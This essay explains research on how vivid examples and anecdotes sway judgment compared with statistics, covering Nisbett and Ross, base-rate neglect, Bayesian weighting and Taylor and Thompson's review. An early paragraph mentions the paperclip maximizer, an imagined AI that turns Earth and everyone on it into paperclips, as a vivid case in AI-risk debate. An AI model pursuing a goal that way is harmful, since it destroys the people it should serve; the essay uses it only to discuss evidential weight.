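# Vividness and Concrete Examples in Judgment, from Classic Experiments to the Paperclip Maximizer

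## What is vividness, and how much weight does one example deserve?

Information is vivid when it stirs feeling, is easy to picture or comes from close at hand. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued in their 1980 book *Human Inference* that vivid information sways people more than abstract information, even when the abstract information is better evidence. On this view, a single patient's story can outweigh a table of survival rates. Advertisers and campaigners act on this idea, but it has been hard to confirm. In 1982, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments and found little sign of a general effect.

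The paperclip maximizer is a famous vivid example in the debate about the risks of artificial intelligence. It is an imagined AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips, and it ends up turning the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips. Whether this example changes people's estimates of the danger more than its value as evidence justifies depends on what effect vividness generally has on judgment and on how much weight any one example deserves.

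### Vivid and pallid information

Hales, Kuang and Venkataraman (2011), in *Who Believes the Hype?*, quote the three parts of Nisbett and Ross's definition. Vivid information engages the emotions, it is specific enough to call up a picture, and it is close to the person who receives it, whether in time, in place or through the senses. Pallid information makes the same point abstractly, without imagery or emotional interest. Reports of a house fire, for instance, can differ on each part separately:

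| Part of the definition | Pallid version | Vivid version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional interest | The fire caused one death. | The fire killed a father who had gone back in for his daughter. |
| Concreteness and imagery | Smoke made the exit unusable. | Black smoke filled the stairwell until nobody could see the door. |
| Closeness | A fire occurred in a residential building. | Last night there was a fire in the flat below yours. |

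Closeness can make an example better evidence as well as more vivid. A fire in the flat below, for instance, is better evidence about the wiring in a tenant's building than a fire somewhere else. The vividness effect is the extra influence a message has because it is vivid, when a pallid version has the same evidential weight (how far it ought to change a belief). Testing for it takes careful writing, because the two versions should differ only in vividness. In *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, Smith and Shaffer told some readers that alcohol slows reactions and so makes accidents more likely, and told others that the slowed reactions could result in "bloody, bone-crushing accidents". Vividness also comes in degrees. Their readers rated even the pallid message 6.4 on a nine-point scale of vividness, compared with about 8 for the vivid ones.

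Many researchers have used "vividness" more loosely. Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, pooled 43 experiments that made messages vivid in very different ways, such as adding pictures, choosing concrete words, or telling a story instead of giving a statistic. A story and a statistic are seldom equally strong evidence, so comparing them is a poor test of vividness alone.

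A separate literature applies the word "vivid" to mental images, which people rate on a scale from as vivid as normal vision to no image at all. Kind, in *Imaginative Vividness*, argues that this notion is too confused to be useful in philosophy. The objection concerns mental images, while Nisbett and Ross's definition describes a message, which can be the same for two readers with very different powers of imagination.

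### Five things a vivid message might change

A smoker who passes a poster with a photograph of a diseased lung may look at it for longer than at a poster of text (attention) and still remember it a week later (recall). The photograph may raise the smoker's estimate of the chance of lung cancer (judged probability), or it may make smoking seem more repellent and prompt a plan to stop (attitude and intention). Finally, the smoker may simply think the poster would persuade people (felt persuasiveness).

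Vividness can affect one of these outcomes without affecting the others. Nisbett and Ross proposed that vivid information has more influence because it draws more attention and thought and stays more available in memory. According to Smith and Shaffer, later work gave some support to the advantage in memory but generally failed to support the advantage in persuasion. Blondé and Girandola describe two experiments in which people rated a vivid message as more persuasive even though it had not changed their attitudes more. Attention is a weak outcome to test because Nisbett and Ross's full definition already describes vivid information as likely to attract and hold attention, so a finding that it does so comes close to restating the definition.

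Judged probability is the most direct measure of distortion, because an estimate can be too high or too low given the evidence. It is harder to show that an attitude or intention is mistaken. A smoker who already knew the cancer statistics and quits after seeing the photograph has not misjudged any probability.

Effect size, a statistical term that recurs in this research, is written d and is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. Suppose readers of a vivid warning rate a risk at an average of 56 on a hundred-point scale, readers of a pallid one rate it at an average of 50, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20. Then d is 6/20, or 0.3, and if the scores follow a bell curve, about 62% of the vivid group score above the pallid group's average. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

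A moderator is a condition that makes an effect larger, smaller or reversed. In an experiment by Hales and colleagues, the moderator was whether participants stood to gain from a rise or a fall in a company's share price. The researchers gave participants financial data on the company and news flashes in vivid or pallid language, then paid them for accurate forecasts of its earnings growth. When the news was mostly good, vivid wording raised the forecasts of those who stood to gain from a fall and made little difference to the rest.

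Mediation analysis is a statistical test of whether one measured variable accounts for another's effect on an outcome. If vivid wording sways judgment because people remember it better, its effect should shrink once the analysis holds recall constant. Blondé and Girandola cite an experiment in which photographs made arguments easier to recall and shifted judgments, but the recall did not explain the shift. This test is weaker than a direct experiment because the researcher assigns the wording at random but can only observe who remembers what.

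### Availability

The availability heuristic is the mechanism people most often confuse with vividness. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, defined it as judging how frequent or likely something is by how easily instances come to mind. The heuristic usually works well because common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes instances easy to recall.

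Their best-known demonstration did not use vivid material. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Of these, 105 chose the first position for most of the letters, and the median estimate was that the letters appeared first twice as often as third. All five are more common in third place. People search their memory for words by the opening letter, so words beginning with K come to mind more easily than words like "acknowledge", where K is the third letter.

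Vividness is a property of a message, while availability depends on a person's memory at the moment of judging. A vivid event can raise availability. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that many readers will have temporarily felt that an accident was more likely after passing an overturned car. Repetition can also raise availability, even for dull material. McKenzie, reviewing the research on judgment, reports that many people wrongly think homicide is a more common cause of death than diabetes. One count found three times as many newspaper articles on homicide as on deaths from disease, although disease killed a hundred times as many people. Homicide is vivid, but people also read about it more often, so we can't tell from the error alone whether vividness or repetition is responsible.

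### Evidential weight

To call a judgment distorted, one needs a standard for where it ought to have ended up. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much weight a piece of evidence deserves. It is the probability of getting that evidence if the belief is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the belief is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should leave the belief unchanged, and evidence with a ratio of 4 should multiply the odds of the belief by four.

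A problem that McKenzie takes from Tversky and Kahneman illustrates the rule. A cab has been in a hit-and-run accident at night, in a city where 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. These percentages are the base rates, meaning how often each colour occurs in the whole relevant group. A witness says the cab was Blue, and in tests the witness names either colour correctly 80% of the time. The odds of Blue start at 15 to 85. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, so the odds become 60 to 85, a probability of 41%. The median answer people gave was 80%, as if they had ignored the base rates.

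The benchmark is open to question even if the arithmetic is correct. McKenzie reports the psychologist Michael Birnbaum's objection that a witness who knows most cabs are Green might say "Blue" only when very sure. If the witness adjusts for the base rates to maximise correct answers, the probability that the cab was Blue is 82%, almost exactly what people said. The weight a report deserves depends on how it came about, which matters a good deal for anecdotes.

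### One bad Volvo

*Popular induction* (Nisbett, Borgida and colleagues, 1982; first published in 1976) describes an imaginary buyer choosing between a Volvo and a Saab. The experts at *Consumer Reports*, an American product-testing magazine, prefer the Volvo, and its readers' Volvos have the better repair record. The buyer decides on a Volvo. Then an acquaintance at a party describes a brother-in-law's Volvo. Its fuel-injection computer failed, then the rear end, then the transmission and clutch, and after three years the owner sold it for junk. Most people sense that they would hesitate. Yet the story adds only one car to the records of several hundred, which moves the average "by an iota", in the chapter's words.

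Some invented figures show how small the iota is. Suppose the records cover 400 Volvos, of which 40, or 10%, had a serious failure. Adding the brother-in-law's car makes that 41 out of 401, or 10.2%. The severity of his car's problems also makes little difference. If the 400 cars needed $500 of repairs on average and his needed $3,000, the average would rise to about $506. If Saabs fail at a rate of 15%, the buyer would have to hear of 24 failed Volvos in a row before Volvos had the higher failure rate.

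The odds form gives the same answer. A failed car is twice as likely if 20% of Volvos fail as if 10% do, so the story has a likelihood ratio of 2. With even starting odds, the 400 records make the 10% rate about 2.4 million times as likely as the 20% rate. Adding the story from the party halves that to about 1.2 million.

Even a ratio of 2 is too high, because it treats the brother-in-law's car as a random draw. People are more likely to tell stories about cars that fall apart than about cars that run reliably. Suppose the acquaintance knows ten Volvo owners and would mention a disaster if any of them had suffered one. The buyer would then have a 65% chance of hearing such a story if a tenth of Volvos fail and an 89% chance if a fifth do, a ratio of only about 1.4. Fallacy Files' *The Anecdotal Fallacy* makes a similar point about news stories, which are an unrepresentative sample even in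 large numbers because extreme events are more likely to be reported.

In *The half life of trust*, Stafford defends the buyer who hesitates, on the grounds that trust fades as information passes from person to person. The buyer doesn't know which owners supplied the magazine's figures, how they were chosen, or how the organisation compiled their answers, but he can question the man at the party directly. This is a fair reason to discount the magazine's records, but the discount would have to be drastic. On the same invented figures, one bad car tips the choice towards the Saab only if the buyer treats the 400 records as worth fewer than 17. The anecdote is also second-hand, since the man at the party is describing somebody else's car. Stafford's argument is strongest when the buyer suspects bias, for instance that the manufacturer pays for good ratings, because more records of the same kind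 would not remove it.

### What a single case can do

One case can prove that something is possible. If a dealer says that the fuel-injection computer never fails, the brother-in-law's repair bill refutes the claim, because the bill would have zero probability if the claim were true. But the bill doesn't show whether such failures happen to one car in five or one in fifty thousand. An invented case shows even less, at most that a description is coherent and consistent with what is already known.

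A case can also reveal a mechanism, and then it may be strong evidence about other cases. Suppose a mechanic finds that the car's computer failed because of a seal that the factory fitted to every car of that year. That one car is now evidence about all of them. How well a finding generalizes also depends on the kind of trait. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* contrasts the claim that all the passengers on a bus are moving north with the claim that all of them were born on a prime-numbered day of the month. Checking one passenger nearly settles the first claim but provides almost no support for the second. The philosopher Charles Peirce drew a similar distinction in *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), noting that colouring often varies within a species while the number of principal bones is the same across large classes of animals, so one animal is better evidence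 about the bones of others of its kind than about their colouring.

Finally, a case can expose a fault in a statistic. Suppose the magazine surveys only people who still own their cars. The brother-in-law junked his Volvo after three years, so the survey would have missed him and anyone else with a car that bad. His story then deserves far more weight than one extra entry in the table. It justifies looking for the number of scrapped Volvos, though it does not supply that number.

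Vividness causes an error only if it changes a judgment more than the example justifies. Experiments that compare vivid and pallid versions of the same evidence cannot show this on their own. If two groups start with the same beliefs and end with different estimates, at least one has misjudged the evidence, but it may be the group that read the pallid version and gave a sound warning too little weight. A driver who has always ignored accident figures, and who slows down after passing an overturned car, may now be judging the risk more accurately.

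## Why did Nisbett and Ross say that concrete cases outweigh statistics?

Nisbett and Ross based their claim largely on experiments that Nisbett had run with colleagues at the University of Michigan. The experiments began as a test of Harold Kelley's theory of how people explain behaviour. As Gigerenzer recounts in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), Kelley, a psychologist, proposed in 1967 that ordinary people look for causes much as a statistician analyses data. For instance, if almost everyone in an audience laughs at a comedian, the comedian is probably funny, but if only one person laughs, the cause is probably something about that person. Psychologists call facts about how most people behaved "consensus information", which is a kind of base rate. Nisbett and Eugene Borgida suspected that people made little use of it.

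### The seizure study

In 1975 Nisbett and Borgida told students about a well-known experiment on helping. According to Big Think, its participants sat in separate booths and took two-minute turns talking over an intercom about their lives and problems. One voice belonged to an actor, who faked a seizure and cried for help. Of the 15 people who heard this, four went to help at once, five came out only after a long delay, and six never left their booths.

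Some of the students learned these results, while others learned only how the experiment worked. Both groups then watched short filmed interviews with two of the participants, who seemed pleasant and talked about their hobbies and plans. The students guessed how each participant had behaved. Knowing the results changed neither their guesses nor their explanations, according to the summary in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues, 1983). Students who knew that most participants had failed to help were just as likely to blame a participant's personality for not helping as students who assumed that most had rushed to help.

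Nisbett and Borgida described the procedure to another group of students, showed them the two interviews, and then told them that neither person had helped. When asked how the participants as a whole had behaved, these students guessed the low rate of helping quite accurately. They had learned from two cases what the other students had failed to learn from the full results. Nisbett and Borgida thought that their experiments had "bleak implications for human rationality", a phrase that Kornblith quotes in *Inductive Inference and Its Natural Ground* (1993).

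Generalising from two people can be reasonable. If a student starts out treating every proportion of prompt helpers as equally likely, Bayes' rule says that seeing two people fail to help should lower the student's estimate from 50% to 25%. The full results, in which four of 15 people helped at once, should lower it to 29%. The two cases should have less effect on a student who strongly expects people to help. If that expectation is as strong as one based on ten earlier observations, eight of them of people helping at once, the two cases lower the estimate from 80% to 67% and the full results lower it to 48%. The two cases should also count for less if the student suspects that the experimenter picked them for effect. On any of these assumptions, the full results should have changed the students' expectations, and a chat about hobbies gave them little reason to treat either person as an exception.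 Ignoring the full results was therefore a clearer mistake than generalising from the two people.

### Choosing courses

In Borgida and Nisbett's 1977 experiment, psychology students early in their degree said which advanced courses they intended to take. One group first read the average ratings that earlier students had given each course. Another group heard a few older students rate the courses in person and comment briefly on them. A third group received no evaluations. The spoken comments substantially shifted students' choices toward the recommended courses, while the averages had little effect.

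The averages were a much better guide to how much the typical student had liked a course. If individual ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, the average of three ratings will typically miss the true average by about 0.6 of a point, and the average of 50 by about 0.14. But the remarks may have contained information that the averages left out. A course can have a middling average because half the class loved the mathematics and the other half hated it. A student who knows which half they would be in can learn more from one sentence about the mathematics than from the average.

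### One welfare recipient and one prison guard

Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980) tested whether people would discount a case after being warned that it was unusual. In one experiment, participants read about a woman on welfare. According to Macmillan's textbook summary, *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, this was a vivid story of someone who abused the system, and it made people's attitudes towards welfare less favourable. The shift occurred whether the researchers had called the woman typical or atypical of welfare recipients. In a companion experiment, participants watched an interview with a supposed prison guard who seemed either humane or brutal. Their views of prison guards in general shifted towards their impression of him, even when the researchers had said that he was not typical.

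The "typical" and "atypical" groups responded in the same way to evidence of very different weight. If a brutal guard is reliably described as typical, people can learn a good deal about other guards from him. If he is atypical in his brutality, most guards are less brutal than he is, and he should not make anyone think worse of them. So the two groups can't both have judged the evidence correctly, unless participants had some reason to disbelieve the label.

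The experiment did not vary vividness, however, since participants saw the same guard or read the same story under both labels. The result shows that people are poor at allowing for a biased sample. A striking story could therefore mislead them, but a dull story about one person might have done so too. The welfare experiment is also weaker evidence of error, because it measured attitudes rather than estimates of how common abuse is.

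### The mechanisms in *Human Inference*

Nisbett and Ross drew this work together in 1980 and offered several reasons why vivid information should have more influence. People are more likely to notice it. It also stays in their thoughts longer, which gives them time to rehearse it and elaborate on it with related memories. A story about one welfare recipient, for example, might remind a reader of a neighbour or a film. Rehearsal and elaboration make the story easier to recall when the reader next makes a judgment. Emotion strengthens these effects, because an angry reader pays closer attention to the story and keeps thinking about what caused the anger.

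If memory matters most, the advantage of vivid information should grow over time, as the pallid information fades. Reyes, Thompson and Bower tested this prediction in a mock trial. But memory doesn't explain the seizure study well, because the students made their guesses in the same session in which they learned the results and had little time to forget them. Emotion doesn't explain it well either, since the interviews were bland.

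Elaboration is a better explanation. A student who hears that a pleasant person ignored a seizure has to explain why, and may conclude that anyone might freeze in that situation or wait for somebody else to act. That explanation applies to the other participants too. A student who reads that six out of 15 people never helped doesn't have to explain any one person's behaviour. On this account, the cases had more influence because they prompted causal reasoning, and a statistic presented in the right way could prompt it too.

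### What else differed between the conditions?

In each experiment the concrete information differed from the statistics, or from having no case at all, in more than vividness.

| Experiment | Concrete information | Comparison | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure study | Two filmed people, neither of whom had helped | Results for all 15 people | Number of people; unanimous rather than mixed results; the question asked |
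| Course choice | Spoken remarks from a few older students | Average ratings from many students | Source; amount of detail; social presence; ease of understanding |
| Welfare recipient and prison guard | One person, labelled typical or atypical | The same person under the other label, or no case | The label changed while vividness stayed the same |

In the seizure study, the two groups of students even answered different questions. One group was given the statistics and predicted what two individuals had done, while the other was told about the individuals and predicted the statistics. The study therefore didn't compare how students made the same judgment from vivid and pallid versions of the same facts.

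The course experiment has the most rival explanations. The older students were identifiable people who had taken the courses, so listeners could judge whether to trust them. They gave reasons as well as ratings, and because they were in the room, they were harder to ignore than a sheet of paper. Even the ratings may have been easier to understand when spoken, because "I'd give it a four, and I'd take it again" needs no interpretation, while an average of 3.8 means little to someone who doesn't know what other courses score. To isolate vividness, an experimenter would have to present the same remarks from the same students to one group in lively language and to another in flat language. Comparing speech with a typed transcript would isolate the effect of having the speaker present. The course experiment compared a panel with a table of averages, so it could not isolate either effect. Problems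 of this kind contributed to Taylor and Thompson's sceptical verdict two years after *Human Inference*.

The claim had already spread to other fields by then. Saks and Kidd (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Adjudication*, argued that expert witnesses who report statistics probably sway jurors less than witnesses who describe a case. They gave the example of two colleagues who testified about the reliability of eyewitnesses. One explained the research on perception and memory. The other showed slides, told stories about police mistakes and had the jurors make perceptual errors themselves, and was more successful at making juries sceptical. But the two witnesses may have differed in other ways, and jurors who had just misperceived something had real evidence of how easily it happens.

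Saks and Kidd's other example was a lawsuit that depended on whether the Mashpee Wampanoag were a tribe. The plaintiffs' lawyers feared a defence sociologist's survey data and persuaded the judge to exclude it. The sociologist could then testify only about personal observations, and the defence won. Saks and Kidd thought the lawyers had made a mistake, because the observations would have been more persuasive than the data. The verdict can't confirm this, since nobody knows what the jury would have done with the survey. Saks and Kidd did at least say openly that they were using anecdotes because anecdotes persuade.

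### Neglect of base rates without vividness

In the chapter that contains the Volvo story, Nisbett and colleagues compared the neglect of consensus information with Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people neglect base rates. The comparison made the seizure result look like part of a general pattern. It also weakens the case that vividness is the cause, because people neglect base rates even when nothing vivid competes with them.

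In one such problem, as Saks and Kidd report it, a man called John is picked at random from a group of 70 lawyers and 30 engineers. He is 39, married with two children, active in local politics, argumentative and articulate, and he collects rare books. People's median estimate of the probability that he was a lawyer was 95%. Others, who believed the group had 30 lawyers and 70 engineers, gave the same estimate. Without a description, people correctly answered 30% for the group with 30 lawyers, so they understood what the numbers meant.

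The same description should make the odds that John is a lawyer 5.4 times as high in the group with 70 lawyers as in the group with 30. If 95% was right for the group with 30, people should have said 99% for the group with 70. If it was right for the group with 70, they should have said 78% for the group with 30. Neglecting the make-up of the group therefore matters little when the description is strong evidence and much more when it is weak. The description is hardly vivid, and Kahneman and Tversky explained the neglect by saying that people judge by resemblance. John sounds like a lawyer, and the make-up of the group has no bearing on what he sounds like.

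The cab problem is an even clearer example, since people relied on the witness's accuracy rate and ignored the proportion of Blue cabs, though both statistics are equally pallid. Tversky and Kahneman also tried a version in which the two companies were the same size but Green cabs caused 85% of the accidents. The new base rate was no more vivid than the old one, but people took it into account, presumably because it suggested a cause, namely that Green drivers were careless.

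Existing beliefs about people may also have made the seizure results hard to absorb. Pietromonaco and Nisbett (1982), in *Swimming upstream against the fundamental attribution error*, had people read about another experiment on helping, in which being in a hurry strongly affected whether participants helped someone in need, while several measures of personality did not. Readers generalised only weakly from this finding. The fundamental attribution error is the tendency to explain behaviour by character and underrate the situation, and a reader prone to it has a reason to resist the finding however vivid the presentation.

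### Was the neglect overstated, or even reasonable?

Nisbett and Ross reported a colleague's reaction to a draft of their review of human error: "If we're so dumb, how come we made it to the moon?" Kornblith, who repeats the remark, thinks this research gave a one-sided picture of human reasoning. Jonathan Koehler argued more specifically, in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (1996), that psychologists had exaggerated the fallacy, since people usually give base rates some weight and how much depends on how the experimenter sets up the task.

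Early evidence for this came from an experiment described in *Use of consensus information in causal attributions* (1976), in which people explained why someone had chosen a particular item from a set. Consensus information influenced them more when they received it one piece at a time than all at once, and more when they had not seen the items themselves. Some of this variation is sensible, since people who can inspect the items have less need of other people's opinions.

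People may also have had good reason to distrust the figures. Gary Wells and John Harvey suggested in 1977 that Nisbett and Borgida's students might have thought the participants in the helping experiment were an unusual group. Consensus information did affect people's explanations when Wells and Harvey told them that a sample was random. Cheng and Novick (1990) questioned whether the bias against consensus information was inherent. They argued that experimenters had often left out some of the relevant information, so participants had to fill the gaps with assumptions.

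Koehler also doubted that base rates are as easy to identify outside the laboratory as they are in a puzzle. *Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996), a commentary on his article, goes further and argues that the fallacy depends on a set-up in which one item is clearly the base rate and another is clearly about the individual. Real situations may not divide up this way. John, for instance, belongs to the group of 100, but also to the group of men who collect rare books and the group of people active in local politics, each with its own proportion of lawyers. This objection is weaker against the seizure study, because the two people in the films came from the group that the results described.

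Gigerenzer went further and argued that most of the supposed errors break no rule of probability. Frequentists define probability as how often something happens in the long run, so they hold that a single event has no probability. Subjectivists do assign probabilities to single events, but Bruno de Finetti, one of the most prominent subjectivists, held that no experience could prove such a judgment right or wrong.

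Gigerenzer and his colleagues also found that the usual evidence of overconfidence disappeared when they asked people about frequencies instead of single events. They asked general-knowledge questions, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants, and had participants state their confidence in each answer. In one experiment with 80 people, average confidence was 67%, but only 52% of the answers were correct. When participants instead estimated how many of their answers in a set of 50 were correct, the average estimate was 52%, and the true figure was 53%. A second experiment, with 97 people, had a similar result.

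This could explain part of the contrast in the seizure study, where the students who ignored the statistics were judging individuals and the students who learned from the two cases were estimating a frequency. But ignoring the statistics still leads to errors. Someone who predicts prompt help from each of the 15 participants will be wrong 11 times, however probability is defined. De Finetti's view doesn't justify the neglect either, because it requires a person's judgments to be consistent with one another. A student who regards the people in the films as ordinary members of the group can't consistently accept the group's figures and then ignore those figures when predicting what each person did.

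### When people do reason statistically

Nisbett and colleagues replied to the critics in 1983 by looking for problems that people get right. They argued that if people use statistical principles in some situations, it is less plausible that they reject those principles or deliberately ignore them in others, and more likely that they find the principles hard to apply, sometimes surprisingly hard.

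People often use statistics in everyday judgments. A grandparent who is puzzled that all nine grandchildren are boys sounds reasonable, but one who is puzzled that all three are boys sounds odd, because everyone can see that it might be chance. (The probability of all boys is one in 512 with nine children and one in eight with three.) Similarly, nobody thinks a student is brilliant for getting an A+ in an exam if nobody scored below A−. People use the results of the whole class, which are a base rate, to judge how hard the exam was.

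The same people can fail on a problem with the same structure. Kahneman and Tversky asked which hospital has more days when at least 60% of the births are boys, one with 15 births a day or one with 45. Most people said the two would have the same number. The small hospital has such days about 30% of the time and the large one about 12%. Nisbett and colleagues suggest that people compare 60% with 50%, which is the same comparison for both hospitals, and that they have little experience of samples of this size.

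They concluded that people are more likely to reason statistically when they can see how the sample arose, when the role of chance is obvious, or when their culture treats statistics as the proper way to think about the subject. Training in statistics also helps, including with everyday problems. In one of their experiments, participants imagined exploring an unfamiliar island and estimated how widely each observation applied to things of the same kind. They generalised from one sample of a new metal that conducted electricity, but were much more cautious about concluding from one obese islander that the others were obese. Like statisticians, they took account of how much metals and people vary.

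In another of their problems, a student called David has to choose between two colleges. His friends at one like it and his friends at the other have many complaints, but when he spends a day at each, he gets the opposite impression. Many participants thought David should trust his own visit over his friends' much longer experience. Other participants read that he had chosen what to see at each college by dropping a pencil on a list of classes and activities, and more of them sided with the friends. His day at each college was just as vivid in this version, but participants gave it less weight once they noticed how much of it depended on chance.

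## Why did Taylor and Thompson call the effect elusive?

Taylor and Thompson checked the claim in *Human Inference* against the existing experiments. Their review in *Psychological Review*, "Stalking the Elusive 'Vividness' Effect", covered more than a dozen studies, according to Myers (2009) in *The Persuasion Effects and Mechanisms of Vivid Imagery Inducing Strategies*. The results fall into five groups because researchers had made their messages vivid in very different ways. The examples in this table are invented, but the results come from Myers.

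| What made the message vivid | Example from a campaign for smoke alarms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete wording | "It shrieks until you get out of bed" against "It emits a loud sound" | No consistent advantage |
| Pictures | A leaflet with a photograph of a burnt kitchen against the same leaflet without it | No advantage |
| Video | A film of a firefighter's talk against a recording or transcript | No consistent advantage |
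| Personal contact | A visit to a burnt house against an account of someone else's visit | No inherent advantage |
| Case histories | The story of one family's fire against the yearly number of fires | Case histories had more influence |

Concrete wording and pictures make a message easier to imagine, and personal contact brings it closer, so these studies tested two of the three parts of Nisbett and Ross's definition. They tested the third part, emotional interest, less thoroughly. Myers points out that most of the early experiments did not engage people's emotions, and that the few that did rarely measured them.

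If meeting people is not generally more persuasive than hearing from them indirectly, the students in the course-choice experiment who followed older students' spoken advice may have been swayed more by the reasons the older students gave than by meeting them.

Taylor and Thompson concluded that the vividness effect was "weak if existent at all" (quoted by Blondé and Girandola). They limited this verdict to the laboratory evidence available at the time, and blamed much of the confusion on researchers' loose and varied definitions of vividness. "Elusive" fit the results because the effect appeared in some experiments and not in others. A few years later, in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, Kisielius and Sternthal (1986) similarly reported that vividness often made no difference to attitudes, but sometimes made them more favourable and sometimes less.

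A small but real effect could produce a record like this. Taylor and Thompson compared the findings of separate studies without pooling them into an average. Suppose vividness has an effect of d = 0.3, and each experiment has 40 people in the vivid group and 40 in the pallid group. Only about 27% of such experiments would detect the effect by the usual standard of statistical significance. On average, a dozen of them would produce about three successes and nine failures, so the effect would look inconsistent even though it was the same size in every experiment.

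This possibility is only a limited defense of Nisbett and Ross's claim that vivid information often outweighs pallid information that is much better evidence. An effect that strong should have been easy to find when the two versions of a message made the same point.

### Case histories against statistics

The studies of case histories seem to provide the support that Nisbett and Ross needed, and some later writers have used them that way. Freling (2014), for instance, cites the review to support the claim that anecdotes influence many judgments more than statistics do. According to Myers, though, the result could have other explanations.

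The effect is hard to isolate because a case history can differ from a statistic in its influence for two reasons. The case may change people's judgments a lot, or the statistic may hardly change them at all. Suppose that people who have read nothing on the subject guess that 30% of welfare recipients cheat. One group reads a reliable survey that puts the figure at 5%, and lowers its average guess only to 27%. Another group reads a story about one cheat and raises its average guess to 36%. The groups end up nine points apart, and the story accounts for six of those points. But the first group made the bigger mistake, because it lowered its guess by only three points when the survey should have lowered it by about 25.

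Even the six points may have little to do with vividness. A dull paragraph about the same cheat might have raised the guess to 35%, in which case the lively writing added only one point. To measure the effect of vividness, an experimenter needs a third group that reads the dull paragraph. A fourth group could see the survey result in a vivid form, such as a drawing of twenty welfare recipients with one coloured red. If the drawing lowered guesses much further than the bare percentage did, part of the problem would be that people find percentages hard to use.

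The rest of the review gives some reason to suspect that the effect comes from how people treat statistics. Vivid information had a reliable advantage only when researchers compared a case with a statistic, not when they varied the wording, the pictures or the medium. The cab problem showed that people also neglect base rates when nothing vivid distracts them. People seem to use base rates more under some conditions, although Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank note that researchers often report only a weak effect. So the apparent power of a story may depend partly on how the experimenter presents the competing statistic.

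The two explanations call for different remedies. If vividness misleads jurors, a judge could protect them by having the witness tell the story in flat language. If jurors make poor use of statistics, flat language would help little, and the judge would do better to have someone explain where the figures came from and what they imply about the case. Stories can do harm under either explanation, since someone who learns too little from a survey and then hears a story still ends up with a mistaken belief.

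### Competition for attention

Taylor and Thompson also had to explain why the effect seems so obvious in everyday life. They suggested, among other things, that laboratories remove the main advantage of a vivid message, which is that it attracts attention. In the usual experiment, as Smith and Shaffer describe it, participants have nothing to look at but the message and know that the experimenter expects them to concentrate on it. Under those conditions people carefully read even a dull message that they may ignore outside the laboratory.

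Suppose a thousand commuters pass a vivid poster and another thousand pass a plain one. The vivid poster gets 300 people to stop and read it, and the plain one gets 100. Each poster persuades a tenth of its readers, so the vivid poster persuades 30 people and the plain one persuades ten. If an experimenter instead makes a thousand people read each poster, each persuades 100. The experimenter would find no vividness effect, although the vivid poster is three times as effective on the street.

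On this account, vividness changes which evidence people receive, so their beliefs can be badly distorted even if they weigh that evidence correctly. Suppose a question has four arguments on each side, and each argument doubles the odds of the side it supports. Someone who notices all eight should finish where they started. But if one side's arguments are vivid and the other's are dull, a person might notice four vivid arguments and only one dull one. Starting from even odds, that person would reach odds of eight to one without misjudging any argument. The remedy would be to look for the dull arguments, since being more sceptical of the vivid ones would not reveal what was missing.

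The idea is plausible, but it did poorly in early tests. In 1983 Taylor and Wood ran several studies in settings meant to resemble ordinary life. People heard vivid or pallid radio messages, either with their full attention or while distracted. According to Myers, none of the studies showed that distraction weakened vivid messages less than pallid ones. Shedler and Manis used a similar method in 1986 and had no more success. Frey and Eagly (1993), in *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, even found that vivid messages were less persuasive than pallid ones when people came across them seemingly by accident.

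These tests don't entirely rule out the explanation. A study participant who hears a radio message while doing something else is still more likely to notice it than a commuter is to notice a poster. The advantage Taylor and Thompson had in mind would be greatest for people like the commuter, who can miss the message completely. A better test would put up a vivid poster and a plain one in similar stations and count how many passers-by later acted on the advice, including those who never noticed a poster.

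Arguments can also compete within a single message that presents both sides of a question. Shedler and Manis did find an immediate effect of vividness with such a message, which raised the possibility that vivid arguments have more influence when the opposing arguments are dull. But Myers notes that other experiments with two-sided messages had not found a similar effect.

### Mistaking interest for persuasion

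The intuition itself might be wrong. In a 1988 paper with Collins and Wood, Taylor and Thompson asked whether the vividness effect was "elusive or illusory". They reported the two experiments mentioned earlier, in which people rated vivid messages as more persuasive than pallid ones, even though the vivid messages changed their attitudes no more.

In one of these experiments, described by Myers, the researchers made a message vivid with concrete and colourful language. They then asked participants "How persuasive do you think this message was?" and how far it had influenced their own opinions on the issue. Vivid language raised participants' ratings of how persuasive the message was, but not their ratings of how far it had influenced them.

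Collins and colleagues suggested several ways this illusion could arise. People remember vivid material better, and may take a clear memory of a message as a sign that it changed their minds. They also find vivid messages more interesting and attention-getting, and may assume that such messages persuade. More generally, people may hold a "naïve theory" of persuasion that anything colourful and memorable is also convincing.

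The answers to the two questions fit the naïve theory best. If people had mistaken interest or a good memory for a change in their own views, vivid language should also have raised the personal ratings. It raised only the ratings of the message in general, which participants could give without examining their own opinions, just by noticing that the language was colourful and applying a common belief about its effect.

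People may still become confused about their own views over longer periods. Suppose a smoker quits because cigarettes have become too expensive and a doctor has been nagging. A year later, the smoker may have forgotten the conversations with the doctor but still remember a photograph of a diseased lung, and may give the photograph the credit. Friends who hear the story would then have another anecdote suggesting that vividness persuades. Researchers who question people straight after the message would miss this mistake.

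The finding is a reason to be cautious about claims that a vivid example has swayed other people. Somebody who makes such a claim has usually noticed that the example is striking and inferred its effect on everyone else. Participants in the 1988 experiments had the same information when they overrated the vivid messages. If observers all rely on the same naïve theory, a hundred who call an advertisement persuasive may provide hardly more evidence than one. The lawyers in the Mashpee case and the psychologists who criticised their tactics could both have been guessing in this way.

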